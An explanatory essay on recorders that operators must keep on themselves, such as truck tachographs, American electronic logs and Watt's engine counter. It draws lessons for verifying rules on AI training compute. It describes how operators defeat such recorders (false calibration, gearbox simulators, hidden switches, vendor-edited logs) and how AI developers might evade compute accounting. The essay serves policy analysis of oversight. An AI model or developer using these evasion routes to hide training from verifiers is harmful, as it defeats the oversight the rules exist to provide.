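# Tamper-resistant recorders imposed on their own operators, and what they predict for enforcing AI training rules

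## What a recorder imposed on its operator is, and why AI training raises the question

Some laws and contracts require an organisation to keep equipment that records its conduct for outsiders to check. European trucks carry tachographs, which log speed and driving time. American power plants have gas analysers in their chimneys, and nuclear facilities have seals from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In each case, the monitored organisation holds the equipment and often employs or hires the people who repair it, so it has many chances to tamper with the record. Researchers have proposed similar instruments for the computers companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI), and the older cases offer some evidence of how well these might work.

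James Watt used an early version of this arrangement. Anderson (2020), in *Monitoring and Metering*, recounts that Watt licensed his steam-engine patents with a sealed counter of engine revolutions, which his inspectors read periodically to bill the customer for royalties. One such counter survives from 1775–1785. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *Watt's engine counter and framed diagram*, describes a locked box that sat on the engine's beam. It counted strokes, since the pumping engines in the Cornish mines rocked a beam up and down. Inside, a pendulum drove a train of counting wheels, with dials in powers of ten.

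The lock protected Boulton and Watt's royalty. According to Smiles's *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, the mine owners paid for the engine, and Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton took one-third of the value of the fuel it saved compared with the ordinary engine of the day. Nobody could run both engines in the same shaft, so Watt calculated what an ordinary engine would have burned and scaled the answer by the stroke count. *Engine Dues*, an appendix on these contracts, works through the method for the Hallamanin mine. An ordinary engine lifting the same load at six strokes a minute would have burned about 2,500 bushels of coal in thirty days of unbroken running, which is 259,200 strokes. If the counter showed half that number, the notional consumption halved and the royalty fell with it, so the mine saved money on every stroke that went unrecorded.

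The quarrels continued, with mine owners objecting that the counter registered short strokes as full ones. In 1779 Watt reported one such dispute to Boulton and claimed that an allowance for short strokes would come to less than two shillings and sixpence a month. By 1780 Boulton wanted to replace metering with a fixed annual payment because, Smiles writes, the owners were so tempted to evade the tables and the partners had so much reason to suspect them of it. The Wheal Virgin mine agreed to £2,500 a year for five engines. Smiles mentions no owner who opened the box, and *Engine Dues* gives another reason for the change, that the arithmetic was too complicated for the mine owners ever to accept fully. The episode is therefore weak evidence about tampering, but better evidence that a locked record does little to resolve disputes between parties who disagree about what it should measure.

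### Operator, verifier, recorder

The operator is the organisation being observed, which owns or physically controls the equipment carrying the recorder. In Cornwall, this was the mine. The verifier is whoever relies on the record. Today this is usually a regulator, an inspectorate or a treaty body, but in Cornwall it was Boulton and Watt themselves. The recorder is the whole chain from sensor to stored record, including seals, keys and software. Watt's recorder was the pendulum, wheels, dials and lock together.

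Watt's locked box was tamper-resistant, meaning hard to alter without special effort. A lead seal is tamper-evident, meaning a person can get past it but will leave a sign that an inspector can find. To seal a bag, somebody ties a string around it, passes the loose ends through a soft lead disk and squeezes the disk in a hand press that stamps a pattern on both faces. A thief has to cut the string or tear the lead to reach the contents. Johnston (2006), who ran a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that probed security devices for weaknesses, objects in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* to calling seals tamper-resistant at all, because many of them break easily and they are valuable because they are hard to repair.

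For electronics, too, evidence may be the more realistic goal. Anderson argues in a companion chapter, *Security Printing and Seals*, that somebody who dismantles a smartcard and extracts its secret keys should at least be unable to reassemble it into something that passes close examination. This only helps if somebody examines the card closely and knows what to look for. Johnston's team showed 72 tamper-detection experts food and drug products, some of which an undergraduate had quickly opened and restored with readily available tools. The experts did no better than random guessing. The result does not carry over directly to industrial seals, because consumer packaging is cheap and Johnston thinks it is poorly designed. But inspectors of industrial seals also need training and a genuine sample to compare.

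### An adversary with custody

The operator of a recorder has the device all year, can study it at leisure and may profit from each false reading, whereas a burglar has only a few minutes in a building where he has no right to be. The operator also has a legitimate reason to service the device, because instruments need calibration and parts wear out. A verifier therefore cannot treat every broken seal or missing hour of data as a crime, and the operator knows this. For example, static electricity destroys perhaps 1% of the smartcards in digital tachographs every year, and Anderson notes that prosecutors therefore struggle to act against a driver who occasionally destroys one on purpose.

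People who live with a device for long enough can find ways to defeat it without much expertise, as happened with prepayment electricity meters in South Africa, on which Anderson consulted. When lightning destroyed meters, customers received credit for whatever they said they had left, and some then began damaging meters to imitate lightning strikes. Nobody had specified a test for low voltage, and one make of meter jumped to maximum credit whenever the supply voltage sagged. Young people in Soweto noticed and learned to cause the sag for a whole neighbourhood at once. The company responsible had to pull 100,000 meters out of service and almost went bankrupt.

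Much cheating leaves the device untouched. In procedural fraud, the recorder accurately records a situation that the operator has faked. For example, a driver who has used up his legal hours inserts a friend's card, and the tachograph correctly logs that the friend's card was in the slot. This kind of fraud accounted for about 70% of the convictions in a survey that predates digital tachographs. Input tampering corrupts the signal before the device records and signs it, for instance on the way from the gearbox sensor to the tachograph. A digital signature is a mathematical stamp showing that nobody has altered a record since the device made it, so a number that was false when it reached the device still gets a valid signature. Stronger cryptography doesn't help with either kind of cheating, because both happen before the device signs the record.

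### Four recorders in use

The tachograph records a truck's speed, distance travelled and the driver's activity, for police and vehicle inspectors to read at the roadside or at the company's premises. Falsifying the record allows the same driver to work longer days and make faster trips. The rules on driving hours exist because tired drivers kill people. Anderson attributes 20% of accidents in Britain to falling asleep at the wheel, compared with 3% to drunkenness.

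In the United States, an electronic logging device (ELD) does part of this work by taking data from the truck's engine and recording the driver's hours for federal and state inspectors. A false log again gives the haulier extra driving time, which it can sell.

A continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) measures pollutants such as sulphur dioxide in a power plant's stack around the clock and reports them to the environmental regulator. A plant that under-reports can save money on cleaning its exhaust gas. It also needs fewer permits where the law requires one for each ton emitted.

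IAEA seals record only whether anybody has opened a container or a piece of equipment since the last inspection. Some are loops of optical fibre. The inspector photographs the end of the fibre bundle and compares the picture with a later one, which will differ if somebody has cut or replaced the loop. The operator here may be a state, and a seal that wrongly looks intact would let it move nuclear material without the inspectors' knowledge. The state would gain much more from this than a driver gains from a few extra hours on the motorway, and the IAEA has no police force.

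### What a rule on AI training would need to record

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a training run is the long computation that sets them. A program gives the model some data, measures how far the output falls from the target, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. An AI chip is a processor designed for this arithmetic and for fast links to other chips. A data centre houses the chips and the power supply, cooling and cabling that let thousands of them work on one run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, estimated that large runs at that time used hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months, a scale that inspectors could hope to detect.

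Finding the building does not reveal what goes on inside it. Shavit points out that training a model for a socially useful purpose requires the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in the code and the data. He also explains that honest developers might want a verifier because rival companies or countries may all prefer to test their models more carefully, but each may still cut corners if it cannot see whether the others are being careful. Under an agreement to follow training rules, a developer that falsified its record would gain a stronger model, or a forbidden one, while its competitors held back. Shavit therefore assumes a "covert adversary", one that will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant, which would also describe most trucking companies that cheat.

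Training rules differ in what they ask of a recorder. A rule on quantity limits how much computation a run may use. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the total for a run is roughly

total FLOP = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved.

For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. A limit in FLOP is the rule closest to Watt's counter, and it has a problem similar to the counter's problem with short strokes. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, so whoever sets the limit has to specify whether the two kinds of operation count equally.

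A declaration rule requires the developer to say which runs took place. Shavit's example is a duty to report large training runs, so that a regulator learns of new capabilities or competitors gain some confidence in each other. A developer can break such a rule by leaving a run off an otherwise accurate list. The verifier can detect the omission only by checking whether the declared workloads account for everything the chips could have done. This check, called compute accounting, needs a reliable count of the chips as well as a record from them.

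A rule on content governs what the developer trained the model to do. It might forbid training text that contains code for breaking into computers, or cap the share of training that uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward. Shavit imagines a rule that combines conditions: a model that has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code must stay below a set score on a chosen test. To check content rules, the verifier needs evidence about the code, the data or the weights themselves, because even an accurate count of chip-hours shows almost nothing about whether the developer complied. These are the developer's most valuable secrets, so it has a legitimate reason to resist the recorder, though it may also want to hide a violation.

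### Owned and rented compute

How much the verifier must rely on the recorder depends on who owns the chips. When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider meters chip-hours for billing and cannot charge for hours it fails to record. It therefore has an interest in a full count, while the developer has an interest in a low one. The developer's engineers usually have no access to the building and no control over the metering software. A verifier can ask both companies for their figures and compare them.

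This second record has limits. An invoice shows how long the chips ran and for which customer, which bears on quantity and to some extent on declaration, but it shows almost nothing about content. A developer can also spread its runs over several providers, none of which sees the total. The provider's opposing interest is weaker if it has invested in the developer or depends on it for much of its revenue. A company such as Google, which sells cloud computing and also trains its own models in its own data centres, has no outside provider to invoice it for those runs.

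A developer that owns its chips controls the machines, their logs and the staff who maintain them, and no outside supplier sends it invoices that an outsider could trust. Its position is roughly that of the Cornish mine owners who dealt with Boulton and Watt. The partners put up their first engines in Cornwall without agreeing terms. When Watt later asked for royalties, Smiles writes, the owners answered that they had paid for the engines and that the partners could not take them away. Watt resolved to draw no more plans until the customer had signed, reasoning that his power before an order was greater than "that of the Lord Chancellor". Governments that control the supply of AI chips have similar leverage before delivery, but they have already given up some of it. According to Shavit, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of these chips by 2023. Many lacked the security features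 that his monitoring scheme requires, and governments might be unable to add them later, or even to find the chips.

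## Protecting the signal before it is recorded: truck tachographs

European regulators have changed the tachograph several times to protect the signal that reaches it. After most of these changes, drivers, haulage companies or the workshops they paid found another way to falsify the signal. A verifier that relied on measurements from inside a developer's data centre could face the same problem.

### From the gearbox to the driver's card

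A fitter screws a motion sensor into the truck's gearbox. As a shaft turns, the sensor sends electrical pulses along a cable to the vehicle unit, a box in the cab with a clock, a memory, a printer and slots for two cards. The unit counts the pulses and converts them into distance and speed. The conversion depends on wheel size, so a fitter has to calibrate the unit for each truck. The driver inserts a smartcard that identifies him and keeps its own copy of his hours. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) describes a card that holds at least 28 days of records. The vehicle unit can hold a year of them.

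National authorities issue four kinds of card. Each driver may have only one driver card. Haulage companies have cards for downloading their own data and locking it against other companies. Police and vehicle inspectors use control cards to read the memory of the units and driver cards they check. Designated staff at manufacturers and approved workshops use workshop cards to activate and calibrate the equipment.

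The workshop card is especially useful to a cheat, because its holder can change how the unit converts pulses into distance. Many cardholders work for private businesses that depend on hauliers for custom. Europe had around 9,000 approved workshops in 2011, and enforcement bodies worried that some belonged to the hauliers whose trucks they calibrated.

### What British inspectors caught

Before 2006 most new trucks in Europe had an analogue tachograph. It scratched the speed, distance and type of work onto a waxed paper disc, and the driver wrote his name, starting place and odometer reading in the middle. *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (Anderson, 1998) reports a study, funded by the British government, of how people cheated the paper system and what a planned smartcard system would change. Its figures came from a UK Vehicle Inspectorate survey of 1,060 convictions, 854 of drivers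 and 206 of haulage companies.

| Class of offence | Drivers | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural fraud | 68% | 71% |
| Interference with the power, pulses, cables or seals | 25% | 21% |
| Tampering with the instrument itself | 5% | 7% |
| Radio-controlled devices | 5 convictions | 1 conviction |

A very common procedural fraud was "ghosting", in which a company makes its charts look as though it employs more drivers than it does. Anderson's example is a company with depots in Dundee and Southampton that sends one truck each way every day. The trip of about 800 km takes about ten hours, longer than one driver may legally drive every day, so the company should employ four drivers.

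Instead it employs two drivers. Each leaves his own depot in the morning, and they meet at Penrith, in the north of England. They swap trucks, put new charts in the tachographs and drive home. Each man has driven for about ten hours and has two charts for the day. If police stop the Southampton driver on his way home, he shows them today's chart from Penrith to Southampton, yesterday's from Southampton to Penrith, and one from the day before from Penrith to Southampton. He appears to drive for five hours a day and to spend every other night in Penrith. He has hidden the other half of his charts, but the ones he shows are accurate, so a more secure sensor would have made no difference.

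Other procedural frauds relied on what the driver wrote or said. Some drivers presented a hitch-hiker as the co-driver. Others gave a starting point with a common name, such as La Hoya, which 17 Spanish villages share, so that inspectors could not easily check the recorded distance against a map. Companies often colluded. Anderson reports that when inspectors demanded the charts along with pay records and ferry tickets, the office that held them would often burn down.

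Tampering with the instrument usually meant calibrating it falsely, often with a fitter's help. Corrupt fitters commonly set it to show about 90% of the true speed. At that setting, an 800 km trip from Dundee to Southampton would be recorded as 720 km.

These percentages cover only the offences that inspectors could find and prove, which may differ a lot from the offences people committed. The clearest example is the radio-controlled device, which was hidden in the truck's wiring and let the driver use a key fob to lower the recorded speed or set it to zero, then return the tachograph to normal before an inspection. Only six convictions involved these devices, but police intelligence suggested that their use was becoming widespread. Officers who caught a truck speeding but could not find the device had trouble getting a conviction, because an apparently well-calibrated tachograph contradicted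 their radar, and its seal made the false record more credible.

Anderson could offer only the opinion of informed people in Britain on the true extent of cheating. They thought 5–10% of drivers were persistent offenders and about half offended occasionally. The persistent offenders tended to work for particular companies. When inspectors examined those companies' vehicles closely, they found signs of past tampering on 20–40%.

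### How electronic sensors made tampering easier

Older tachographs took their input from a rotating wire cable. Anyone who jammed it was likely to strip the gears or shear the cable, and the damage was hard to explain. Manufacturers then replaced the cable with a sensor that sent electrical pulses, which a driver could interrupt and restore without breaking anything. Convictions for tampering with the supply to the tachograph rose tenfold, which Anderson attributes to the change of equipment. Part of the rise could reflect inspectors getting better at finding these offences, but he also notes that they took time to recognise each new technique, which would have kept convictions down at first.

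The first fixes had mixed results. Armoured cables made it harder to short-circuit the pulses. New features to detect a cut in the power supply worked badly on several models, and drivers could still plausibly blame a blown fuse. One truck model ran its anti-lock brakes from the same circuit as the tachograph, but many drivers disabled the circuit even though they lost the anti-lock brakes too.

The law had given drivers another reason to tamper. Heavy trucks had to have speed limiters, which usually took their reading from the tachograph, so a driver who only wanted to go faster had to tamper with the record of his hours as well. *Monitoring and Metering* calls this a design error and concludes that one device should not protect several things that people want to get around.

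Fitters secured the joint between the sensor and the gearbox with wire and a lead seal, which was meant to reveal tampering. This protection depended on the fitter's honesty, and some fitters took bribes to attach the wire so that it could come loose without breaking. Prosecutors had difficulty proving who was responsible, because the workshop kept the seals and did not assign them to individual fitters.

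### Sharing a secret key when the fitter may be bribed

By 1998 most people involved agreed that the signal from the sensor to the vehicle unit needed encryption. The two devices share a secret key, the sensor uses it to encrypt its pulses, and the unit rejects anything encrypted with a different key. A device spliced into the cable can still block the signal, but it cannot produce a false one that the unit will accept.

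The hard part is getting the same key into both devices. Sensors wear out, so somebody has to repeat the process in the workshop, and the obvious person is the fitter. But a fitter who knew the key could sell it or load it into a fraudulent sensor. One supplier proposed putting an identical key in every sensor, which would have saved fitters any work with keys, but anyone who extracted the key from one sensor would have had it for all of them. A telephone hotline for issuing keys would also have been risky, because garage staff had long abused such services to get unlocking codes for stolen cars.

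*Monitoring and Metering* describes the eventual solution, "trust on first use". When a new vehicle unit first receives power alongside a sensor, the sensor sends it a secret key, and from then on the unit accepts only that sensor. The fitter never has to see the key. If the sensor fails, someone with a workshop card can erase the stored key so that the unit can pair with a replacement. The unit permanently records each time this happens.

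Such a scheme cannot stop a corrupt fitter from pairing the unit again, but it leaves a record that an inspector can compare with the truck's repair history. The pairing is therefore tamper-evident at best. In at least one model it was not even that, because the unit logged a change of sensor with the same code as a power cut, so an inspector reading the log could not tell a possible fraud from an ordinary electrical fault.

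The encryption also covered only part of the wiring. In one early digital unit that Anderson examined, the sensor sent encrypted pulses to the tachograph, but the speed limiter still used unprotected ones, so a driver could still falsify the limiter's input.

Once trucks with encrypted sensors were on the road, the people who had sold the radio-controlled devices brought out a product that simulates a gearbox. It feeds false motion to the truck's genuine sensor, which encrypts the result with the correct key and sends it to the vehicle unit. The encryption still proves that the pulses came from the right sensor, but that sensor is no longer measuring the truck. Others used strong magnets to stop the sensor from detecting movement. Stronger encryption would not prevent either method, because both tamper with the sensor's input. An AI chip that signed a report on a training run would have a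 similar weakness, because the signature could establish which chip produced the report but not whether the developer had labelled the training data honestly.

The European Union banned these devices in 2009 and told its members to look for them. It also changed the specification to require a second source of motion data, independent of the gearbox sensor, in vehicles registered from 2012. The second source could be a satellite signal, the mobile phone network or another moving part of the vehicle. If the gearbox sensor indicates that the truck is parked while the other source shows it moving, the unit can record the conflict. A cheat now has to falsify both signals and keep them consistent. The European Commission expected this to make manipulation more complicated but still possible. That seems right, because both sources are usually on the vehicle, which the haulier keeps.

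### Corrupt workshops

Every technical measure described so far relies on workshops. They apply the seals, set the calibration and pair the sensors, and police often take suspect trucks to them for closer inspection. Misuse of a workshop card can also destroy evidence by making several days of entries in a vehicle unit unreadable, according to *Monitoring and Metering*.

Governments have tried to choose trustworthy people. British mechanics have to pass a criminal records check before they can get a card, but the courts often convict the company rather than the mechanic, and the owners of a dishonest firm can start another one. Britain does not license the companies themselves, and owners who fear a blacklist can use nominee directors. When authorities across Europe selected workshops for digital tachographs, they started from the existing analogue network and tried to leave out workshops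 with a history of fraud. The European Commission repeats an estimate that these made up about 30% of the network.

An ordinary audit is poor at catching a dishonest calibration, because the workshop can do the job properly while the auditor is watching. Dutch inspectors instead turned up at random just after a workshop had calibrated a truck, had the work done again, and compared the two results. The workshop could not tell in advance which job they would check.

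*Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), which still governs tachographs in the European Union, adopted part of this approach. Member states must audit each workshop's procedures at least every two years, though they may do so without visiting. They must also carry out unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of workshops each year. If a country does the minimum and picks at random, a workshop can expect one about once a decade. Workshop cards expire after a year, and the authorities must check the holder's training and reputation again before renewing them.

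The Commission wanted to forbid hauliers from calibrating their own vehicles, but the regulation requires only "appropriate measures" to prevent conflicts of interest between workshops and transport companies, with additional measures where the risk is serious. A haulier can therefore keep some influence over the people who calibrate its recorder.

### Did going digital help?

Anderson concludes in *Monitoring and Metering* that the move from analogue to digital tachographs was no improvement overall, and that Europe needed more enforcement rather than new technology. He had predicted much the same in 1998, when experienced enforcement officers told him that the main problem was priorities, since some countries hardly checked tachographs at all.

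His main argument is that most convictions were for procedural fraud, which digital equipment did little to prevent. It could even make the fraud easier for the two drivers who met at Penrith. Europe did not require hauliers to convert existing trucks, so for about fourteen years a company could run a digital truck alongside an analogue one. Each driver would then have five hours a day recorded on a card and five on a paper chart, and would no longer have to worry about mixing up two charts when police stopped him.

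Driver cards also made new frauds possible. Some drivers got a second card by reporting the first lost or by applying in another country. Others borrowed one from a person who rarely drove heavy trucks. European authorities set up a network called TACHOnet to find duplicates, but in 2011 two countries had not joined, and others often failed to answer queries. Drivers could also avoid a match by leaving out a middle name. Sharing the data became compulsory only in 2018. A driver who destroys his card may drive without one for 15 days while he waits for a replacement.

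Anderson also argued that the digital system gave inspectors less information. Under a microscope, a paper chart showed the truck's speed second by second, and an experienced inspector could often sense that something was wrong with it. Drivers also had to write down where they started and finished. The digital system required only the country, and the design he reviewed kept detailed speeds for just 24 hours. He warned that analogue systems "degrade gracefully under attack" while digital ones fail abruptly. A tampered chart might still look odd to an inspector, whereas a digital unit that had accepted a false signal would report that the driver was within the law.

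The courts also had trouble with the new evidence. Tachographs were the first devices to bring digital signatures into court in large numbers. Judges received the signatures as long strings of characters on small printouts, with no approved equipment for checking them. Police went back to the older procedure of copying a company's disk and sealing the copies in evidence bags. The signatures still made the records harder to forge, but in practice the courts relied on the paperwork showing how police had handled the records.

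The European Commission took the opposite view in 2011, calling the digital tachograph a success. It said that fraud had become much harder to commit and conceal, and that police, enforcement bodies and transport companies widely believed the new devices had reduced it. But it admitted that the quantitative evidence for a reduction was limited, because member states had not reported their figures in a precise enough format and only one set covered the period after the change. That set listed about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks in 2007–2008, and there was no comparable earlier figure.

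European police organisations informally estimated for the Commission that magnets and other devices accounted for around 30% of tachograph offences, and fraudulent use of driver cards for around 40%. These estimates were not based on data and use different categories from the British survey, so they do not show that procedural fraud fell from 70% to 40%, though they do suggest that such fraud remained common.

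The officials Anderson cites and those the Commission cites may both be right. Anderson's officials think that inspectors notice an implausible journey about as often as before, but that the newer cheating devices are harder to find. If so, police would find fewer devices and might reasonably conclude that there was less fraud. Nobody has collected comparable fraud statistics for analogue and digital tachographs, so the claim that digitisation reduced cheating remains unproven. Anderson's claim that it made no overall improvement also rests on judgment, though he can point to specific frauds that survived the change and evidence that was lost with the paper charts.

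He also makes a weaker argument, that companies may have installed digital units early because the units were easier to cheat. By 2008 about 20% of the fleet had them, somewhat more than he expected. But savings would explain the early purchases just as well. The Commission estimated that digital tachographs cut hauliers' administrative costs by €286 million a year, mostly by reducing paperwork.

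### The Commission's case for the smart tachograph

The European Commission considered the digital tachograph a success but proposed a replacement in the same document. Its analysts had found that the encryption would soon be out of date, that the quality of seals varied between countries, and that fake seals were openly on sale. Inspectors wanted the lost location data back. They also wasted much of their time on compliant vehicles, which made up about 80% of those they stopped. Downloading a vehicle unit could take 15 to 60 minutes, compared with one to five for a driver card, so inspectors often read only the card and missed the fuller record in the unit.

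The Commission proposed that the tachograph record its position by satellite and send a short wireless report to roadside inspectors. It estimated that its preferred package of measures would save a total of €515.5 million a year and cost enforcement authorities €46.5 million.

The largest item in the savings was the satellite receiver, and the calculation behind it is revealing. The Commission assumed that six million drivers would each save one minute a day, on 230 days a year, because they would no longer have to type in their location. At an average wage of €15.50 an hour this comes to

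6,000,000 × 230 × (1/60) × €15.50 ≈ €356 million.

Subtracting about €7.5 million a year for the equipment leaves €349 million. This figure includes no benefit from reduced fraud. The Commission said it could not quantify fewer accidents or better working conditions, and it described the effect on compliance as uncertain. The economic case for the smart tachograph therefore rested mostly on reduced paperwork, and its value against cheating has to be argued from how the new functions work.

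### What the new functions add

Satellite positioning lets inspectors check distance independently of the gearbox signal. Under the European Union's regulation, a smart tachograph records the truck's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. A ten-hour drive from Dundee to Southampton would produce five positions. If the gearbox signal accounted for only 600 km, an inspector could see from those positions that the truck had gone farther. The tachograph can also use the satellite signal as its second source of motion data.

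The recorded positions are limited evidence. For privacy reasons, the unit may not permanently store any others, so an inspector sees only a few points along the route. The three-hour points depend on the unit's own count of driving time, so the unit would not record the next one if all its signals showed the truck standing still. The truck's position at the end of the day could still reveal that it had moved. Satellite data also shows where the truck was but not who drove it, so a driver who splits his day between two cards could still have a plausible series of places on each.

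Authentication guards against forged satellite signals. Ordinary positioning signals have a public format and are weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them and make a receiver calculate the wrong place. An authenticated signal carries cryptographic data that lets the receiver check that the message came from the satellite system. *Monitoring and Metering* describes a type of deception in which a transmitter rebroadcasts genuine signals from somewhere else. Authentication alone would not rule this out, because the copied message is genuine. Authentication also cannot help when the receiver gets no signal, in which case the regulation accepts the nearest point where one is available.

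Remote reading helps inspectors decide which trucks to stop. Roadside equipment reads a short list of data from a passing tachograph, including its last two calibration dates, its longest power interruption, any attempted security breach and any conflict between its motion sources. The regulation forbids automatic penalties based on this data, so inspectors must stop and examine the truck before anybody can be fined. The authorities must delete the data within three hours unless it suggests manipulation or misuse. Remote reading only identifies a suspicious truck if the tachograph has detected something wrong. If the tachograph accepts a falsified signal, its report will be clean, and the driver may be less likely to be checked than before remote reading was introduced.

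The regulation also requires security tests at least every two years on equipment already in production. A certification body must confirm that people with "publicly available knowledge" cannot exploit known weaknesses. This standard is modest, because the attackers may include trained fitters with valid workshop cards.

### The second version, and what inspectors have found

Smart tachographs became compulsory in newly registered trucks in June 2019, and a second version followed in August 2023. According to *Smart tachograph 2*, from Ireland's Road Safety Authority, which enforces the rules there, the second version automatically records border crossings, notes the truck's position when it loads or unloads, and can authenticate satellite signals. Europe also dealt with mixed fleets more firmly than it had in 2006. Trucks on international journeys had to replace their analogue and older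 digital units by the end of 2024, and the first smart version by August 2025. Light vans that carry goods internationally for payment followed in July 2026. Vehicles that never leave their own country do not have to convert.

The satellite service needed for this authentication became operational only on 24 July 2025, almost two years after the second version went on sale. In the meantime, manufacturers supplied "transitional" units with authentication switched off, which they could put in new trucks until 24 December 2025. Owners of these trucks do not have to upgrade, so more than two years' worth of new vehicles may carry a second-version tachograph without its main defence against forged positions.

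Remote reading was also slow to reach roadside inspections. From 2019, new trucks could send the data, but until 2024 the regulation let each country decide whether to buy the receiving equipment. Even now it requires governments to equip their inspectors only "to an appropriate extent".

Software fixes can also reach trucks late. European rules make updates compulsory when they correct security defects or respond to reported attacks. In 2026 the RSA listed such updates for units from Continental and Stoneridge, the only two manufacturers with approval for second-version units when it wrote its guidance. Workshops had to install the updates from 15 July and 1 September respectively, when they fitted a new unit or carried out a periodic inspection. A truck inspected shortly before those dates can wait until its next inspection, which may be two years later, so a flaw that the manufacturer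 has already fixed could remain in its unit until then.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) gives Europe-wide enforcement figures for 2019 and 2020, just before these changes. Inspectors checked about 4.1 million vehicles at the roadside in those two years, 74% of them with digital tachographs. Offences involving recording equipment, which include malfunctions as well as manipulation, made up 9% of the 2.25 million offences detected, down from 12% of 3.41 million in 2017–2018. Their number roughly halved, from about 400,000 to 200,000, while the number of working days that inspectors checked fell by only 8%. Britain's departure from the figures explains very little of the drop. There may have been less tampering, or inspectors may have found less of it, particularly during the pandemic. Few trucks had a smart tachograph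 by then, so the decline is almost no evidence of whether the new functions work. Europe missed the Commission's 2011 target of eliminating the most serious tachograph offences by 2020, unless nearly all of the remaining 200,000 offences were malfunctions or minor misuse.

Old tampering methods can still work on new trucks. *Routine roadside check in Germany ends with €30,000 fine*, from the transport news site trans.info, describes a truck that had been registered for less than two weeks. Inspectors noticed irregularities in the driver's recorded hours, measured the control unit's power consumption, and concluded that the unit was no longer in its original condition. A workshop took it apart, and a search of the cab turned up a hidden switch. On a test drive, the switch made the tachograph record rest at 0 km/h while the truck was moving. It also disabled the anti-lock brakes and stability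 control, because the truck's other systems received the same false information.

Police said that they had caught the same Turkish haulage company using an identical manipulation in July. The company and the driver denied the allegations. The article does not give the tachograph's version, so the case does not show that the newest units have been defeated. The irregular hours first made inspectors suspicious, but they needed a power measurement, a workshop and a test drive to establish what the switch did.

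## Approving the device and limiting who can edit the record: American electronic logs

European tachograph rules guard mainly against tampering by the driver, his employer and the workshop. American electronic logs also depend heavily on the vendor, which supplies the device and usually stores the records on its own servers. Federal officials now accuse some vendors of falsifying logs for their customers. A corrupt tachograph fitter has to work on each truck separately, but a vendor can remotely change the records of every truck it serves.

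### What an ELD records and who may change it

Most American drivers of freight trucks may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working period, after ten hours off duty. Since December 2017, federal law has required most of them to log those hours with an electronic logging device (ELD). The ELD reads from the engine's electronic control unit whether the engine is running, whether the truck is moving, and how many miles and engine hours the truck has accumulated. It adds the time and an approximate location, and assigns all of this data to whichever driver has logged in. Once the truck is moving at five miles an hour, the ELD must automatically switch the driver's status to "driving".

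Engine data can't show whether the driver of a parked truck is unloading it or asleep in the bunk, so the driver enters that himself and sometimes gets it wrong. The federal rule lets him correct such entries if he adds a note explaining why. His employer may propose a correction, but the driver must confirm it. The device must keep the original entry and identify who made the change. For example, if a driver stops work at six in the evening but forgets to log it until seven, he can change that hour to off-duty, and an inspector can see both versions.

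Automatically recorded driving time has stronger protection, because the software must not let anybody shorten it. The exceptions concern who was driving. Two drivers who share a truck can correct a mix-up between them, and a driver can claim a trip recorded while nobody was logged in.

An ELD that follows these rules is tamper-evident, but the vendor writes the software that enforces the rules. A dishonest vendor can replace an entry and leave no trace. The rule also requires an authentication value in the device's output, which gives some protection against outsiders, but the vendor's system produces that value and could produce one for a false log too. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, normally has no earlier copy to compare. According to *General FAQ's* (2017), a set of the agency's answers about the mandate, the agency keeps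 no ELD data unless there is a violation.

### Vendors that certified their own devices

Vendors have been able to register ELDs with FMCSA since February 2016, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*. A vendor declared that its device met the specification, and FMCSA added the device to a public list without testing it, though the agency published test methods that vendors could use. In its official paperwork notice, *Electronic Logging Device (ELD) Vendor Registration*, FMCSA estimated that each response would take a vendor 15 minutes.

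Heavy Duty Trucking reported that PIT Group, a Canadian testing organisation, had begun offering independent device tests before the mandate, and that a vendor called ERoad had signed up. But American law did not require a test, and a trucking company that wanted easily altered logs had no reason to look for a vendor that had passed one.

The list also went out of date. In *How Accurate Is FMCSA's List of Registered ELDs?*, Lockridge (2019) reported visiting the website of every company on the list and finding that a number had gone out of business or stopped selling ELDs. Trucking companies were nevertheless responsible for checking periodically that their device was still listed.

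At first, FMCSA removed very few devices. In early 2024, FleetOwner's *FMCSA revokes five registered ELDs* reported at least 917 registered devices and 185 revoked ones. Vendors had withdrawn 163 of the 185 because they had stopped supplying the product or gone out of business, and FMCSA had revoked the other 22 in the eight years since registration opened. So few revocations could mean that nearly all vendors met the specification, but FMCSA tested no devices in advance, so it was also unlikely to find the vendors that didn't.

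### Log editing as a service

The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which sets standards for roadside inspections, found cases in 2025 in which vendors had edited logs themselves. The source for this is a policy director at the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby group, cited in Lockridge (2025), *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System*. Jeremy Disbrow, an inspection specialist at CVSA, gave Transport Topics an example of what inspectors find. A fuel receipt and a shipping document place a driver in Fargo, North Dakota, at 11 in the morning on 1 January. His log shows that he collected the load in Fargo on 30 December and was in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 1 January. The false log dates the trip about two days too early, so he appears to have had time to rest.

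An inspector can spot this only if the other documents are genuine. Disbrow, describing what inspectors report, also said that tampered logs usually look perfect and that vendors often alter the shipping papers to match. He did not estimate how many logs are false.

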